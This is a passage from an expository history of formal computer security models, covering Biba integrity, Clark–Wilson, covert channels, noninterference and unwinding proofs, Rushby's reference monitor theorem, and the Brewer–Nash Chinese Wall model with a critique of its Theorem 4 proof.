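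For fixed labels, Denning proposed checking the whole program before it runs. The programmer declares a label for every variable, and the compiler verifies that information may flow from each tested variable to every variable assigned in the branches that depend on the test. It would reject the two-line program. It would also reject a program that tested the secret and then set public to 0 in either case. That program reveals nothing, but the compiler compares labels and ignores values. The method also needs source code with visible branches, and developers who track labels around language-model agents do not have such code for the model itself.

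### Biba's integrity rules

All these rules concern secrecy, and Bell–LaPadula's rules let Cath's uncleared program corrupt the advisory firm's secret files. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba addressed this problem with a second kind of label, the integrity label, which marks how trustworthy data is.

The best-known version of Biba's model, strict integrity, has two rules:

- a subject may read an object only if the object's integrity label dominates the subject's;
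- a subject may alter an object only if the subject's integrity label dominates the object's.

The rules of Biba's strict integrity policy are Bell–LaPadula's with the comparisons reversed. A subject may not read down or write up, so information cannot flow from less trusted places to more trusted ones.

Suppose the firm keeps a register of its clients' bank accounts and gives it a High integrity label. An email from an unknown address, stating that Company A has changed banks, gets a Low label. Only a program running at High may alter the register, and it may not read the email. A program running at Low may read the email but cannot pass its contents to the High program through a file, because any file the Low program can write to is also Low, and the High program may not read it. The email therefore cannot change the register, however it is worded.

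Biba also described a low-water-mark variant, which lets a subject read less trusted data but then lowers the subject's label to match. A program that starts at High can open the email, but it then runs at Low and can no longer alter the register. This is more convenient than refusing the read, but labels creep downward, so a program that reads widely soon loses the right to alter anything important.

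The email might be genuine, but under either version somebody still has to phone Company A and enter the new number from a High session. The rules restrict who may make the change but provide no procedure for turning an untrusted claim into a trusted record.

### One label or two

If a system enforces both models with the labels already on the files, each subject can read and alter only objects at its own level. Let L(s) be the subject's label and L(o) the object's. Bell–LaPadula allows a read only if L(s) ≥ L(o), and Biba allows it only if L(o) ≥ L(s). Two different labels cannot each dominate the other, so the two must be equal. The same reasoning applies to altering an object. No information can therefore pass between levels, and Ann's Secret program could not read the newsletter.

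Sandhu recommends two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. A program at Secret with High integrity then has the following access:

| Object | Secrecy rules allow | Integrity rules allow | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, High integrity | read, alter | read, alter | read, alter |
| Secret, Low integrity | read, alter | alter | alter |
| Unclassified, High integrity | read | read, alter | read |
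| Unclassified, Low integrity | read | alter | nothing |

The stranger's email belongs in the last row. The program may not read the email, because it is untrustworthy, or alter it, because doing so could leak a secret.

The second label adds nothing new mathematically. If the integrity order is reversed, so that Low dominates High, Biba's rules become Bell–LaPadula's. The pairs of labels then form a single lattice, with secret and untrustworthy at the top and public and trustworthy at the bottom. Sandhu concludes that the two models do not differ fundamentally and that a system built to enforce one can enforce the other.

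Steve Lipner tried such a combination on ordinary business data processing. His levels and categories allowed 192 labels, of which he used nine. But he needed further rules that no lattice provides. Production users could run only production programs, nobody could be both a programmer and a production user, and the staff who controlled the system could write to lower levels, which violates the *-property.

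### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that business needed a different kind of model. They said that research on data security had focused on the military's concern with disclosure and neglected the integrity of data, on which commerce depends. An accounts clerk, for example, may read and change the ledger. The firm worries that the clerk will change it wrongly, by mistake or to steal, and comparing labels can't distinguish a correct entry from a fraudulent one.

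Clark and Wilson therefore let users change important data only through certified procedures, which are programs that somebody has examined and found to keep the data consistent. They based this on double-entry bookkeeping, in which a payment changes two accounts, so the program must complete both changes or neither. The system stores permissions as triples of user, program and data, whereas the Orange Book's rules used pairs of subject and object. A triple might let a clerk run the payment procedure on the supplier accounts without letting the clerk open them in a text editor.

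The model also covers untrusted input, such as an email from a stranger. A certified procedure that accepts such input must correctly convert it into valid data or reject it, whatever the input contains. Other rules require the system to authenticate users and every procedure to log enough for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

Separation of duty means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. In purchasing, one employee requests the goods, a second issues the order, a third records the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. The principle also applies to the software, so whoever writes or certifies a procedure may not run it.

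Thirty-eight researchers, designers and security managers met in Massachusetts that October to examine the proposal. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains their findings and a reply by Clark and Wilson. The participants thought the model was a useful first approximation, but incomplete and not entirely consistent. Several showed how to build it on top of systems that already enforced mandatory labels. They came to see the Orange Book as mostly about the operating system and Clark–Wilson as mostly about the applications that run on it, so the two seemed to conflict less.

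Clark and Wilson accepted much of this. They wrote that the contrast between military and commercial practice should not be central, since both sectors need secrecy and integrity, and that they had hoped to make one system useful to both. This seems right, since an army's payroll needs protection from fraud and an advisory firm has secrets. Their remaining point is that a lattice of labels leaves out something that any organisation with a ledger needs.

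They argue for consistency by an induction much like that of the Basic Security Theorem. If the data start out valid, and every certified procedure turns valid data into valid data, then the data stay valid. As with that theorem, the hard part is defining "valid" and certifying the procedures. One group at the workshop doubted whether a series of correct transactions is always correct as a whole, and whether the approach would work for anything but toy systems.

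Clark and Wilson also required a periodic check of the data, similar to balancing the books. They agreed with a critic that, in practice, this check is needed only because nobody fully trusts the other safeguards. The check should include a comparison with the outside world, such as counting the stock in a warehouse. They conceded that this is difficult for data such as forecasts, which have no outside counterpart.

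They called separation of duty probably the least understood part of the model. The workshop could rank some arrangements but had no measure of their strength. Having two people key in the same figures is weak, but the check is stronger if they reach the result by different methods. Assigning staff to the steps at random makes collusion harder, because nobody knows in advance who will handle the rest of a transaction. The workshop's summary describes a case weaker than double keying, in which one person or process indirectly gains control of both duties.

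## Noninterference: defining what counts as a leak, 1982–1992

Access rules control how programs read and write the containers listed in a model, but programs can also communicate through other parts of the machine. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that he learned this at MITRE, just after proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained to a meeting how a high-level program could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota, which Millen found "profoundly disturbing". His proof was sound, but free disk space was not one of the model's containers, so no rule applied to it.

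### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson of Xerox had already described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. The customer can stop the service from reading anything except its input, but the service may still pass that input to its owner. Unlike a bad calculation, which gives the customer wrong answers as evidence, a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

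Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as the service writing the data to a file that its owner can read. Less obviously, the service can encode data in the bill, since the service's owner has to receive a copy. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, while another program detects the changes in the machine's speed. Other users' work makes this signal noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the message through however small the effect.

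File locks provide a cleaner signal. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service opens an agreed file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program tries to open the file for writing and notes whether the system refuses. The service can send a long stream of data by using two more files to mark when each side has finished with a bit. This would also work under Bell–LaPadula, because a high program may read a low file.

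Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths not intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine, and classed file locks separately as storage. Later authors used the term for both. *Covert Channels and Non-Interference* (Young, 2020) defines a covert channel as a path between subjects that uses system resources not designed for communication between them.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. He rejected this as impractical, since even reading from a disk involves the operating system. Under his alternative, the confined program may call other programs, but they must be confined too unless the customer trusts them. The operating system must be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate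 complexity.

Lampson proposed blocking a channel by letting the customer decide what goes into it. The customer could fix the bill in advance, as companies do with purchase orders, and the operating system could slow the service down or add pointless disk operations until the load matched the customer's specification. Lampson expected this to be expensive and suggested that some customers might accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead.

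The Orange Book treated covert channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, objected that slow channels still leak information. They considered a channel that carries one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. By asking the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, a spy could be 99 percent sure of the answer in around five hours. Millen similarly notes that a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second.

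Removing covert channels altogether can waste processor time. If a system gives each level a fixed share of that time to hide how busy its secret programs are, the processor sits idle whenever a level has no work for its share. Proctor and Neumann concluded that a general-purpose processor shared between levels would always have some covert channels. They recommended a separate processor for each level, with only simpler equipment such as disks and network connections shared.

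### A file name that somebody has taken

One of Young's examples shows how little a program needs in order to leak information. Suppose that a Trojan horse in Ann's editor, running at (Secret, {A}), is designed to send one bit to a program that Cath runs at Unclassified. Both programs are written to use the same file name, F0, which no file has yet. The system lets any program create a file at its own label, provided that no file on the machine already has that name.

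Ann's program creates F0 to send a 0 and does nothing to send a 1. Cath's program then tries to create F0. If the attempt fails, the bit was 0, and if it succeeds, the bit was 1.

Neither program broke an access rule. Ann's program wrote only at its own level, and Cath's program did not open a secret file. F0 can even be empty.

Removing the error message, so that a failed attempt to create a file has no visible effect, does not stop the leak. In Young's version of the system, which already works this way, the low program tries to create F0, writes the number 37 into it and reads it back.

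| | Ann's program created F0 | Ann's program did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cath's program creates F0 | no effect | F0 appears at Unclassified |
| It writes 37 to F0 | allowed, as a write upwards | allowed |
| It reads F0 | not allowed, so the system returns 0 | returns 37 |
| It destroys F0 | allowed, as a write upwards | allowed |

The last step frees the name for the next bit. Young explains that in this version the bit is stored in the label of F0. Bell–LaPadula's rules compare labels to protect the contents of files, but here the programs use a label itself to send the bit.

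### Comparing two runs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International, a research institute in California, looked for a definition of a leak that did not mention containers, rather than adding one rule for file names, another for disk quotas, and so on. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), they complained that the literature was full of "security models" but didn't explain what a security model was. They separated the policy from the system model, which describes what the machine does.

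In their approach, a policy is a set of noninterference assertions. Under each assertion, what one group of users does, or does with certain commands, has no effect on what another group sees. Suppose a file doesn't exist at the start, and the commands to create and change it must not interfere with Cath. The system must then keep reporting to her that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone has done with those commands.

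Noninterference assertions can also restrict who may change permissions. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, only a designated security officer can affect anyone by using the commands that change permissions. They preferred these assertions to Bell and LaPadula's trusted subjects because they thought it dangerous to exempt a program from the rules without stating exactly what it may affect.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gave the definition in a tidier notation. The machine has a set of states, with an initial state s₀, and a set of actions, which are the commands that programs issue. Two functions describe its behaviour:

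- step(s, a) is the state that follows when action a takes place in state s;
- output(s, a) is the result that the machine returns for action a in state s.

run(s, α) is the state the machine reaches when it starts in state s and performs the sequence of actions α (alpha) in order.

Each action a belongs to a security domain, written dom(a), which may be a user, a program or everyone at one level. The policy is a relation between domains, where u ⇝ v means "u may interfere with v". Every domain may interfere with itself. At the advisory firm, Cath ⇝ Ann and Cath ⇝ Ben, because both analysts may read the public newsletter. No other interference between different domains is allowed.

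The definition uses a function called purge, which goes through a sequence of actions and deletes those that must not affect a given domain v:

purge(α, v) = α without every action a for which dom(a) ⇝ v does not hold.

The system is secure for the policy if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

The left side is the output a program receives if it performs action a after everything in α has happened. The right side is the output it would have received if the forbidden parties had done nothing. If the two outputs ever differ, information about those parties has reached the program.

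The file-name example fails this test. Let α consist of one action, in which Ann's program creates F0, and let a be Cath's attempt to create the same file. The policy does not allow Ann to interfere with Cath, so purge(α, Cath) is empty.

- With α, the output of Cath's attempt is "name taken".
- With the purged sequence, the output is "file created".

If Cath's program takes the name first and the system then refuses Ann's program, there is no violation. Cath is allowed to interfere with Ann, so the purge deletes nothing and the output is the same with or without it.

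The definition contains no rule about access, so it permits some things that Bell–LaPadula forbids. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* describe a low user who copies one high file into another. Cath, for example, could tell the system to copy the plan of A into an archive with the same label. If the system's replies don't depend on what the plan contains, she learns nothing. Bell–LaPadula would forbid the copy because her program has no right to read the plan.

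### What the definition leaves to the modeller

A covert channel counts as interference only if the model's outputs include whatever the receiver looks at. On KVM/370, an operating system Young describes, programs took turns on the processor, and one could send another a bit by using its whole turn or giving it up early. The receiver read the bit from the clock. If the model leaves out clock readings, the machine can satisfy the definition of noninterference and still have this channel. Including more of what a user can see strengthens the policy but makes the model harder to write and the proof harder to complete.

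The Purdue slides list another assumption, that the initial state contains nothing sensitive and secrets arrive only through actions. Suppose A's plan is already on the disk in the initial state s₀, and the machine prints it for anyone who asks. Cath asks and receives it. Ann has not done anything, so purging her actions does not change what Cath sees, and the condition holds even though Cath now has the plan.

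Later researchers dealt with this by comparing two starting states instead of two sequences of actions. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues call this variant nonleakage. It limits what a domain can infer about the data in the machine, whereas the original definition limits what a domain can infer about other domains' actions. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with computer-checked proofs, proved nonleakage. Nelson and colleagues found several distinct definitions in use for verified systems, so the meaning of a claim that a system "satisfies noninterference" depends on which definition was used.

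Noninterference also can't be checked from a single run. Rushby (2001), in *Security Requirements Specifications*, compares it to the statement that a driver would not have crashed at a lower speed. Both concern something that did not happen. A record of Cath receiving the message "name taken" doesn't show whether Ann was responsible, because that depends on what Cath would have received without her.

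This matters for enforcement because a reference monitor can examine only the run in progress, so it can't refuse an action based on what the output would have been in a different run. In practice it has to enforce a stricter rule about accesses, which Rushby calls a "shadow" of the real requirement, and somebody has to prove that the rule is strict enough.

### Unwinding

The definition covers every possible sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many. *Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) introduced unwinding, a method that replaces this requirement on sequences with conditions on single actions.

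The method starts by deciding, for each domain u, which states look the same to it. Rushby writes s ~ᵤ t when states s and t look the same to u. The relation must be an equivalence, so that, for example, if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. The unwinding theorem states that a system is secure if it meets three conditions:

- **Output consistency:** if s ~ᵤ t and u = dom(a), then output(s, a) = output(t, a). Two states that look the same to a domain give the same results for its own actions.
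- **Step consistency:** if s ~ᵤ t, then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a). If two states look the same to a domain, they still do after the same action in both.
- **Local respect for the policy:** if dom(a) ⇝ u does not hold, then s ~ᵤ step(s, a). An action that must not affect a domain leaves the machine looking the same to it.

We can see why these are enough by comparing two copies of the firm's computer. One receives the full sequence of actions, and the other receives the sequence purged for Cath. Both start in s₀, so they look the same to her at first. We then go through the actions of the full sequence in order.

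1. If an action's domain may interfere with Cath, both copies perform it. By step consistency, they still look the same to her.
2. If its domain may not interfere with Cath, only the copy with the full sequence performs it. By local respect, that copy looks to her as it did before, so it still looks like the other one.

When the sequence ends, the copies look the same to Cath. By output consistency, her next action gets the same result from both, as the definition requires.

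The formal proof is an induction on the length of the action sequence. Franova, Hutter and Kodratoff (2016), in *Algorithmic Conceptualization of Tools for Proving by Induction « Unwinding » Theorems*, tried to prove the result directly for runs that begin in s₀, but got stuck because the machine is no longer in s₀ after its first action, so the induction hypothesis doesn't apply. Proving the claim for any two starting states that look alike solves this problem. Young, in *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem*, avoids it by splitting off the last action instead of the first.

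The file-name system cannot pass, however we define what Cath sees. If she sees only the unclassified files, a state in which Ann has created F0 looks the same to her as one in which nobody has, but her own attempt to create F0 gets different results in the two states, which violates output consistency. If she also sees the list of names in use, output consistency holds, but Ann's creation of F0 changes that list, which violates local respect.

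One repair is to give each label its own set of names, so that an unclassified F0 and a secret F0 can coexist. Whether Cath can create her file then depends only on unclassified names, which Ann's program cannot change.

Rushby also proved a converse, that for any secure system, some choice of which states look the same to each domain satisfies all three conditions. One such choice treats two states as the same for Cath if no series of later actions, followed by one of her own, would give her different outputs. This result guarantees that a suitable view exists but gives a designer little help in finding a convenient one. Millen regarded finding one as the main practical problem, because a poorly chosen view makes a proof fail over leaks that don't exist. He still thought noninterference came closer to the real set of covert channels than earlier flow models such as Denning's.

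### The reference monitor assumptions

Rushby used the unwinding theorem to work out when access rules guarantee noninterference. He first divided the machine's state into named objects, where contents(s, n) is the value of object n in state s. Each domain u has a set observe(u) of objects it may observe and a set alter(u) of objects it may alter. Two states look the same to u, written s ~ᵤ t as before, when every object in observe(u) has the same contents in both.

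He then set out three conditions, called the reference monitor assumptions, that give "observe" and "alter" their ordinary meanings. In each condition, u is the domain that performs action a.

1. If s ~ᵤ t, then output(s, a) = output(t, a). The result of an action may depend only on objects that its domain may observe.
2. If s ~ᵤ t and a changes object n in s or in t, then contents(step(s, a), n) = contents(step(t, a), n). When an action changes an object, the new value may depend only on objects that its domain may observe.
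3. If contents(step(s, a), n) ≠ contents(s, n), then n is in alter(u). An action may change only objects that its domain may alter.

The assumption about new values applies only to objects that the action changes. Ann's program can't observe B's plan, so two states that look the same to it may contain different versions of that plan. If her program doesn't change the plan, the difference remains, and no information has flowed.

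Read strictly, this assumption excludes the append mode in Bell and LaPadula's model. When Ann's program adds a line to the joint memo, which it cannot read, the memo's new contents depend on its old ones. But the proof of Rushby's theorem still works if the assumption covers only objects that had the same contents in both states beforehand, and appending meets that weaker requirement.

The theorem states that a system is secure for the policy ⇝ if it satisfies the reference monitor assumptions and its access table meets two further conditions:

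- if u ⇝ v, then observe(u) ⊆ observe(v), so v may observe everything that u may observe;
- if some object is in both alter(u) and observe(v), then u ⇝ v.

The proof checks the three unwinding conditions. Output consistency is the same as the assumption about outputs.

For local respect, suppose an action by Ann's program changes an object Cath can observe. Ann's program must have had permission to alter that object. The access table allows this only if Ann ⇝ Cath. So if Ann is not allowed to interfere with Cath, her actions change nothing Cath can observe.

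The proof of step consistency starts with two states that look the same to Ben and applies the same action to both. If the action leaves an object that Ben can observe unchanged in both states, the object's contents are still equal. If the action changes the object in either state, the acting domain may interfere with Ben, by the argument just given. Ben can then observe everything that domain can observe, so the two states looked the same to that domain as well. By the assumption about new values, the object gets the same contents in both states.

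In this framework, covert channels have to appear in the access table. Rushby's objects have fixed names, so one can represent the existence of F0 as an object whose value is "taken" or "free". Creating F0 changes that value, so Ann's program must have permission to alter it. The result of Cath's attempt depends on the value, so she must have permission to observe it. The table then permits a flow from Ann to Cath, and the theorem applies only if the policy also permits that flow. One can treat the disk quota that surprised Millen the same way.

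### Bell–LaPadula as a special case

To connect this with labels, give every domain a fixed clearance and every object a fixed classification. In a multilevel policy, u ⇝ v holds exactly when clearance(v) ≥ clearance(u), where ≥ means "dominates". Rushby derived the following corollary. A system that satisfies the reference monitor assumptions is secure for this policy if

- n is in observe(u) only when clearance(u) ≥ classification(n);
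- n is in alter(u) only when classification(n) ≥ clearance(u).

These are the simple security property and the *-property, except that each domain has a single label instead of Bell and LaPadula's clearance and current level.

The main step concerns an object that Ann's program may alter and Ben may observe. The object's classification dominates Ann's clearance, and Ben's clearance dominates its classification. Dominance is transitive, so Ben's clearance dominates Ann's, and the policy permits the flow from Ann to Ben. At the advisory firm, Ben's clearance doesn't dominate Ann's, so no such object can exist.

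Rushby's proof also assumes that everyone cleared for an object may observe it. Bell and LaPadula's requirement for the owner's permission violates this assumption, but the corollary still holds. If outputs and new values depend only on the objects a program may read, they also depend only on the larger set of objects it is cleared for, so the theorem can be applied as if clearance alone were enough.

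### Transitive policies and multilevel policies

A policy is transitive if u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w imply u ⇝ w. Every multilevel policy is transitive because dominance is. Rushby also proved the converse, that every transitive policy is a multilevel policy, even if its author never thought about labels. He noted that Denning had found essentially the same result in 1976.

The proof constructs the labels from the policy. Two domains belong to the same group if each may interfere with the other, and each group is a label. One label dominates another if some domain in the second group may interfere with some domain in the first. Because the policy is transitive, dominance doesn't depend on which members are compared, and two different groups never dominate each other. The labels therefore form a partial order, and u ⇝ v holds exactly when v's label dominates u's.

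Suppose the firm writes down, without mentioning secrecy levels, that Ann and her assistant may share everything, that Ben works alone, and that all three may read what Cath publishes. The construction produces one label for Ann's team, one for Ben and one for Cath. The first two are incomparable and both dominate Cath's, which is the same ordering that the firm's original labels gave these people.

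The equivalence also limits the 1982 definition, which cannot express Sandhu's intransitive policy of releasing secrets only through a sanitising program. The definition forbids the secret side from having any effect on the public side, even through the sanitiser.

### Why the objections to Bell–LaPadula don't apply

Rushby's corollary uses nearly the same rules that McLean had attacked in the 1980s, but it can establish security where the Basic Security Theorem could not, partly because its conclusion is different. Bell and LaPadula's theorem shows that every state obeys the rules, whereas Rushby's corollary shows that forbidden parties do not affect what a user sees. A reader can accept or reject that as a definition of secrecy without knowing the rules.

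Rushby identified two weaknesses in the older model that his version avoids. In Bell and LaPadula's model, "observe" and "alter" are names for entries in a table, and no condition connects them with what the machine does. A designer could swap their meanings, and a system that let everyone read upwards would still obey the rules. In Rushby's version, a system violates the reference monitor assumptions if the output of an action depends on an object that the action's domain has no permission to observe, whatever the designer calls the action.

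The other weakness was in how the model handled changes to labels and permissions. Two of Bell and LaPadula's rules for Multics allowed information to leak because the model did not count the monitor's own tables as objects. A program could therefore affect another by changing a table entry, and no access rule applied. In Rushby's version the tables are fixed, which also excludes System Z.

This solution is fairly drastic, because an advisory firm has to hire analysts and take on clients. For systems that can change their tables, Rushby advised designers to check each table-changing action directly against the unwinding conditions. Denning's method of signalling by raising a file's label would fail that check.

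*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) extends the reference monitor conditions to policies that change while the system runs. It also contains a converse to the soundness theorem, that any system secure for such a policy could have been built with access controls. This result is encouraging for designers who want to rely on access rules, but they still have to show that the machine satisfies the assumptions. They can do this for ordinary software by examining what each operation reads and writes, but this is much harder to do for a trained model.

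## The Brewer–Nash Chinese Wall model, 1989

In May 1989 Brewer and Nash, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, proposed a model without clearances assigned in advance. Instead, whether an analyst may open a file depends on which files the analyst has opened before. The ADEPT-50 system had also tracked what each job opened, but it used the record to label new files, not to decide what the job could open next.

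### What British law asked for

Until 1986, members of the London Stock Exchange had to act either as brokers, who traded for customers, or as jobbers, who traded for themselves. This prevented many conflicts of interest. The exchange abolished the rule on 27 October 1986, and British and foreign banks bought member firms. By February 1987, slightly over half of the 200 member firms belonged to larger groups (Poser, 1988, *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?*). One department of such a group might advise on a secret takeover bid while another traded the target company's shares.

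The Financial Services Act, passed that November, allowed the new regulator, the Securities and Investments Board, to make rules about withholding information in one part of a firm from people dealing with another part. Brewer and Nash cited the Act and one of the Board's rules as evidence that Chinese Walls were a mandatory policy with the authority of law.

That overstates the legal position. Poser quotes the Board's own explanation that the walls were "not actually required". But the law normally treats what one part of a firm knows as known to the whole firm, so a firm without a wall could face severe disclosure requirements. McVea (1989), in *Insider Dealing and the Chinese Wall*, sets out the rule that Brewer and Nash cited. A firm with a conflict of interest could either disclose the conflict and get the customer's consent, or maintain a wall that kept the staff handling the transaction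 from knowing about the conflict. The wall was a legal defence that a large firm could hardly do without.

The legal wall also ran between departments, whereas the model gives each analyst a separate wall. *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, a rule of Britain's present regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, still defines the wall as an arrangement between parts of a business and offers a defence to firms that choose to maintain one. Landwehr had argued that designers must first show that a model represents the regulation accurately. This model represents an individual analyst's professional code better than the statute.

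### Companies, classes and the history matrix

The model arranges information at three levels:

- an object is a file that concerns a single company;
- a company dataset contains all the objects that concern one company;
- a conflict-of-interest class contains the datasets of companies that compete with one another.

Each object o has a label giving its conflict-of-interest class, X(o), and its company dataset, Y(o). Axiom 1 requires objects in the same dataset to be in the same class. Brewer and Nash suggested using the business sectors in stock exchange listings as the classes.

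This means conflicts come in closed groups, so if A competes with B, and B competes with C, then A and C must also count as competitors. T. Y. Lin objected in 1989 that real conflicts need not follow this rule (Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues, *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, 2024).

The history matrix, N, has a row for each subject and a column for each object. N(s, o) is true if subject s has, or has ever had, access to object o, and false otherwise. Axiom 3 sets every entry to false at the start. Granting a request changes an entry to true, and nothing in the model changes it back.

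The subjects in this model are people, whereas in most earlier models they were running programs. Brewer and Nash explained that if each program had a separate access history, an analyst could read the files of two competitors by opening them with different programs. Only two further axioms, adapted from Clark and Wilson's triples, deal with programs. They restrict which programs each person may run and which files each program may open.

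The read rule is axiom 2:

s may access o if and only if, for every object p with N(s, p) = true, X(p) ≠ X(o) or Y(p) = Y(o).

In words, an analyst may open a file if every file the analyst has already opened either concerns the same company or belongs to a different conflict-of-interest class. Brewer and Nash called this the simple security rule, after Bell and LaPadula's. Under axiom 4, an analyst's first request always succeeds, but this already follows from axiom 2 because an empty row contains nothing that could conflict.

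The matrix records only what people have read on this computer. If an analyst joins from a rival firm already knowing Oil Company B's plans, her row is still empty, so the system will let her open Oil Company A's plans.

### The same three files in two orders

The paper's example has three datasets, Bank-A, Oil-A and Oil-B. The bank is in one conflict-of-interest class and the two oil companies are in another. Suppose each dataset contains one file and Ann has just joined the firm. She asks for Oil-A first. Each line of the table shows her row of N after the system handles the request.

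| Ann's request | Decision | N for Bank-A | N for Oil-A | N for Oil-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | false | false | false |
| Oil-A | granted | false | true | false |
| Bank-A | granted | true | true | false |
| Oil-B | refused | true | true | false |

The system grants the request for Bank-A because the only file she has opened, Oil-A, is in another class. It refuses the request for Oil-B because Oil-A is in the same class but concerns a different company. The refusal leaves N unchanged.

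Now suppose she had started with Oil-B.

| Ann's request | Decision | N for Bank-A | N for Oil-A | N for Oil-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | false | false | false |
| Oil-B | granted | false | false | true |
| Bank-A | granted | true | false | true |
| Oil-A | refused | true | false | true |

The files and their labels are the same in both cases, yet Ann ends up with different permissions. When she reads Bank-A's files makes no difference, because Bank-A conflicts with neither oil company. Her permissions depend on which oil company's files she reads first, and the system leaves that choice to her. Brewer and Nash called the policy "a subtle combination of free choice and mandatory control".

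### How many analysts a firm needs

Two theorems show that the read rule prevents a subject from reading competitors' files. By Theorem 1, once a subject has accessed an object, it can access other objects only if they are in the same company dataset or in a different conflict-of-interest class. The proof is by contradiction. If Ann had read two competitors' files, she must have opened one before the other, and axiom 2 would have blocked the later request. By Theorem 2, which follows from Theorem 1, a subject can access at most one company dataset in each class.

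By theorem 3, if a class contains k company datasets, k is the minimum number of subjects needed for every object to be accessible to at least one of them. Each analyst can cover only one company in the class (theorem 2), so with fewer than k analysts, at least one company would have nobody to advise it.

A firm with several conflict-of-interest classes needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. Brewer and Nash gave a case in which this minimum is not enough. A firm has five motor companies among its clients and employs five analysts, each of whom has read the files of a different motor company. All five have also chosen to read Oil-A's files, so none of them can open Oil-B's.

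Five analysts could have covered every client if somebody had told two of them to take Oil-B. But the policy lets analysts choose, and no number of analysts guarantees coverage if they may all choose Oil-A. Since entries in N never return to false, the firm can't fix this by reassigning anyone. It has to hire a sixth analyst and make sure the new analyst picks Oil-B. Theorem 3 therefore gives only a lower bound, and Capozucca and colleagues restated it as one when they checked the model by computer.

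### The write rule

The read rule alone does not keep the oil companies' information apart. Suppose Ann can access Oil-A and Bank-A, and Ben can access Oil-B and Bank-A. Both comply with axiom 2.

1. Ann reads Oil-A's plan.
2. She writes part of it into a file in Bank-A's dataset.
3. Ben reads that file.

Ben now has information about both oil companies. Axiom 6 prevents this by restricting writing. It uses N′, the matrix as it stands after the system grants the request, and y₀, the label of a special dataset for sanitized information, which is company information disguised so that its source cannot be identified:

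s may write to b if and only if N′(s, b) = true and there is no object a that s can read, with N′(s, a) = true, for which Y(a) ≠ Y(b) and Y(a) ≠ y₀.

An analyst may therefore write to a company's dataset only if everything the analyst has read is either about that company or sanitized. The system refuses Ann's write to Bank-A because she has read Oil-A. Brewer and Nash called this rule the *-property, again borrowing the name from Bell and LaPadula.

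The rule is severe, as one can see by working out where Ann may write at each stage of her career.

| Company files Ann has read | Where she may write |
|---|---|
| none | any dataset |
| Oil-A only | Oil-A |
| Oil-A and Bank-A | nowhere |

An analyst loses the right to write about Oil-A when she opens Bank-A's file, even though her clearance and the labels on the files stay the same. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, observed that a subject can get write access only in early states of the system. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, considered the restriction unacceptable in practice and blamed the model's failure to distinguish people from the programs they run.

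The wording also leaves some doubt about what an analyst may do before reading anything. Capozucca and colleagues could not agree whether permission to write also counts as read access. If it does, a new analyst who writes to Oil-A is then barred from the files of Oil-A's competitors. If it does not, the analyst can contribute reports to any number of companies, including competitors, until they first read a company's file. The more permissive interpretation does not break confidentiality, because an analyst who has read no company files can pass on only what they already knew.

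### Does the proof of theorem 4 work?

Theorem 4 states that unsanitized information stays within its own company dataset, while sanitized information may flow anywhere. Together with theorem 2, it would give the firm the barrier it wants. Ben can read only one oil company's dataset, and nothing he reads could contain another oil company's information.

The proof in the paper's annex has three steps.

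1. Let T be the set of all pairs (a, b) such that some subject has accessed both a and b. Information might flow from a to b through that subject.
2. Let T* be the reflexive transitive closure of T. This adds the pairs that a chain of such flows could connect, so if T contains (a, b) and (b, c), then T* contains (a, c). It also pairs each object with itself.
3. Remove from T* every pair that axiom 6 forbids. In each remaining pair (a, b), either Y(a) = Y(b) or Y(a) = y₀, which is what the theorem claims.

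The last two steps of the proof are in the wrong order. The proof first lists every pair of objects where information could travel from one to the other by any chain of flows, then deletes the forbidden pairs. But deleting a pair from the list doesn't break a chain of permitted flows between the two objects.

The proof's method fails on Sandhu's policy of releasing secrets only through a sanitising program. The closure contains the pair (secret, public) because information can flow from secret to public through the sanitiser. Applying the method would mean deleting this pair and concluding that nothing secret ever affects what the public sees, although that flow is still possible. Capozucca and colleagues write that the original proof seems to "just jump to their desired conclusion".

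A valid proof removes the forbidden pairs from T first and then considers chains of what remains. Every single flow from a to b that axiom 6 permits satisfies this condition:

Y(a) = Y(b) or Y(a) = y₀.

Suppose that information flows from a to b and then from b to c, and that both flows satisfy the condition.

- If a is sanitized, then Y(a) = y₀, so the pair (a, c) satisfies the condition whatever c is.
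- If a is not sanitized, then b must be in the same company dataset as a. So b isn't sanitized either, and c must be in the same dataset as b. Therefore Y(a) = Y(c).

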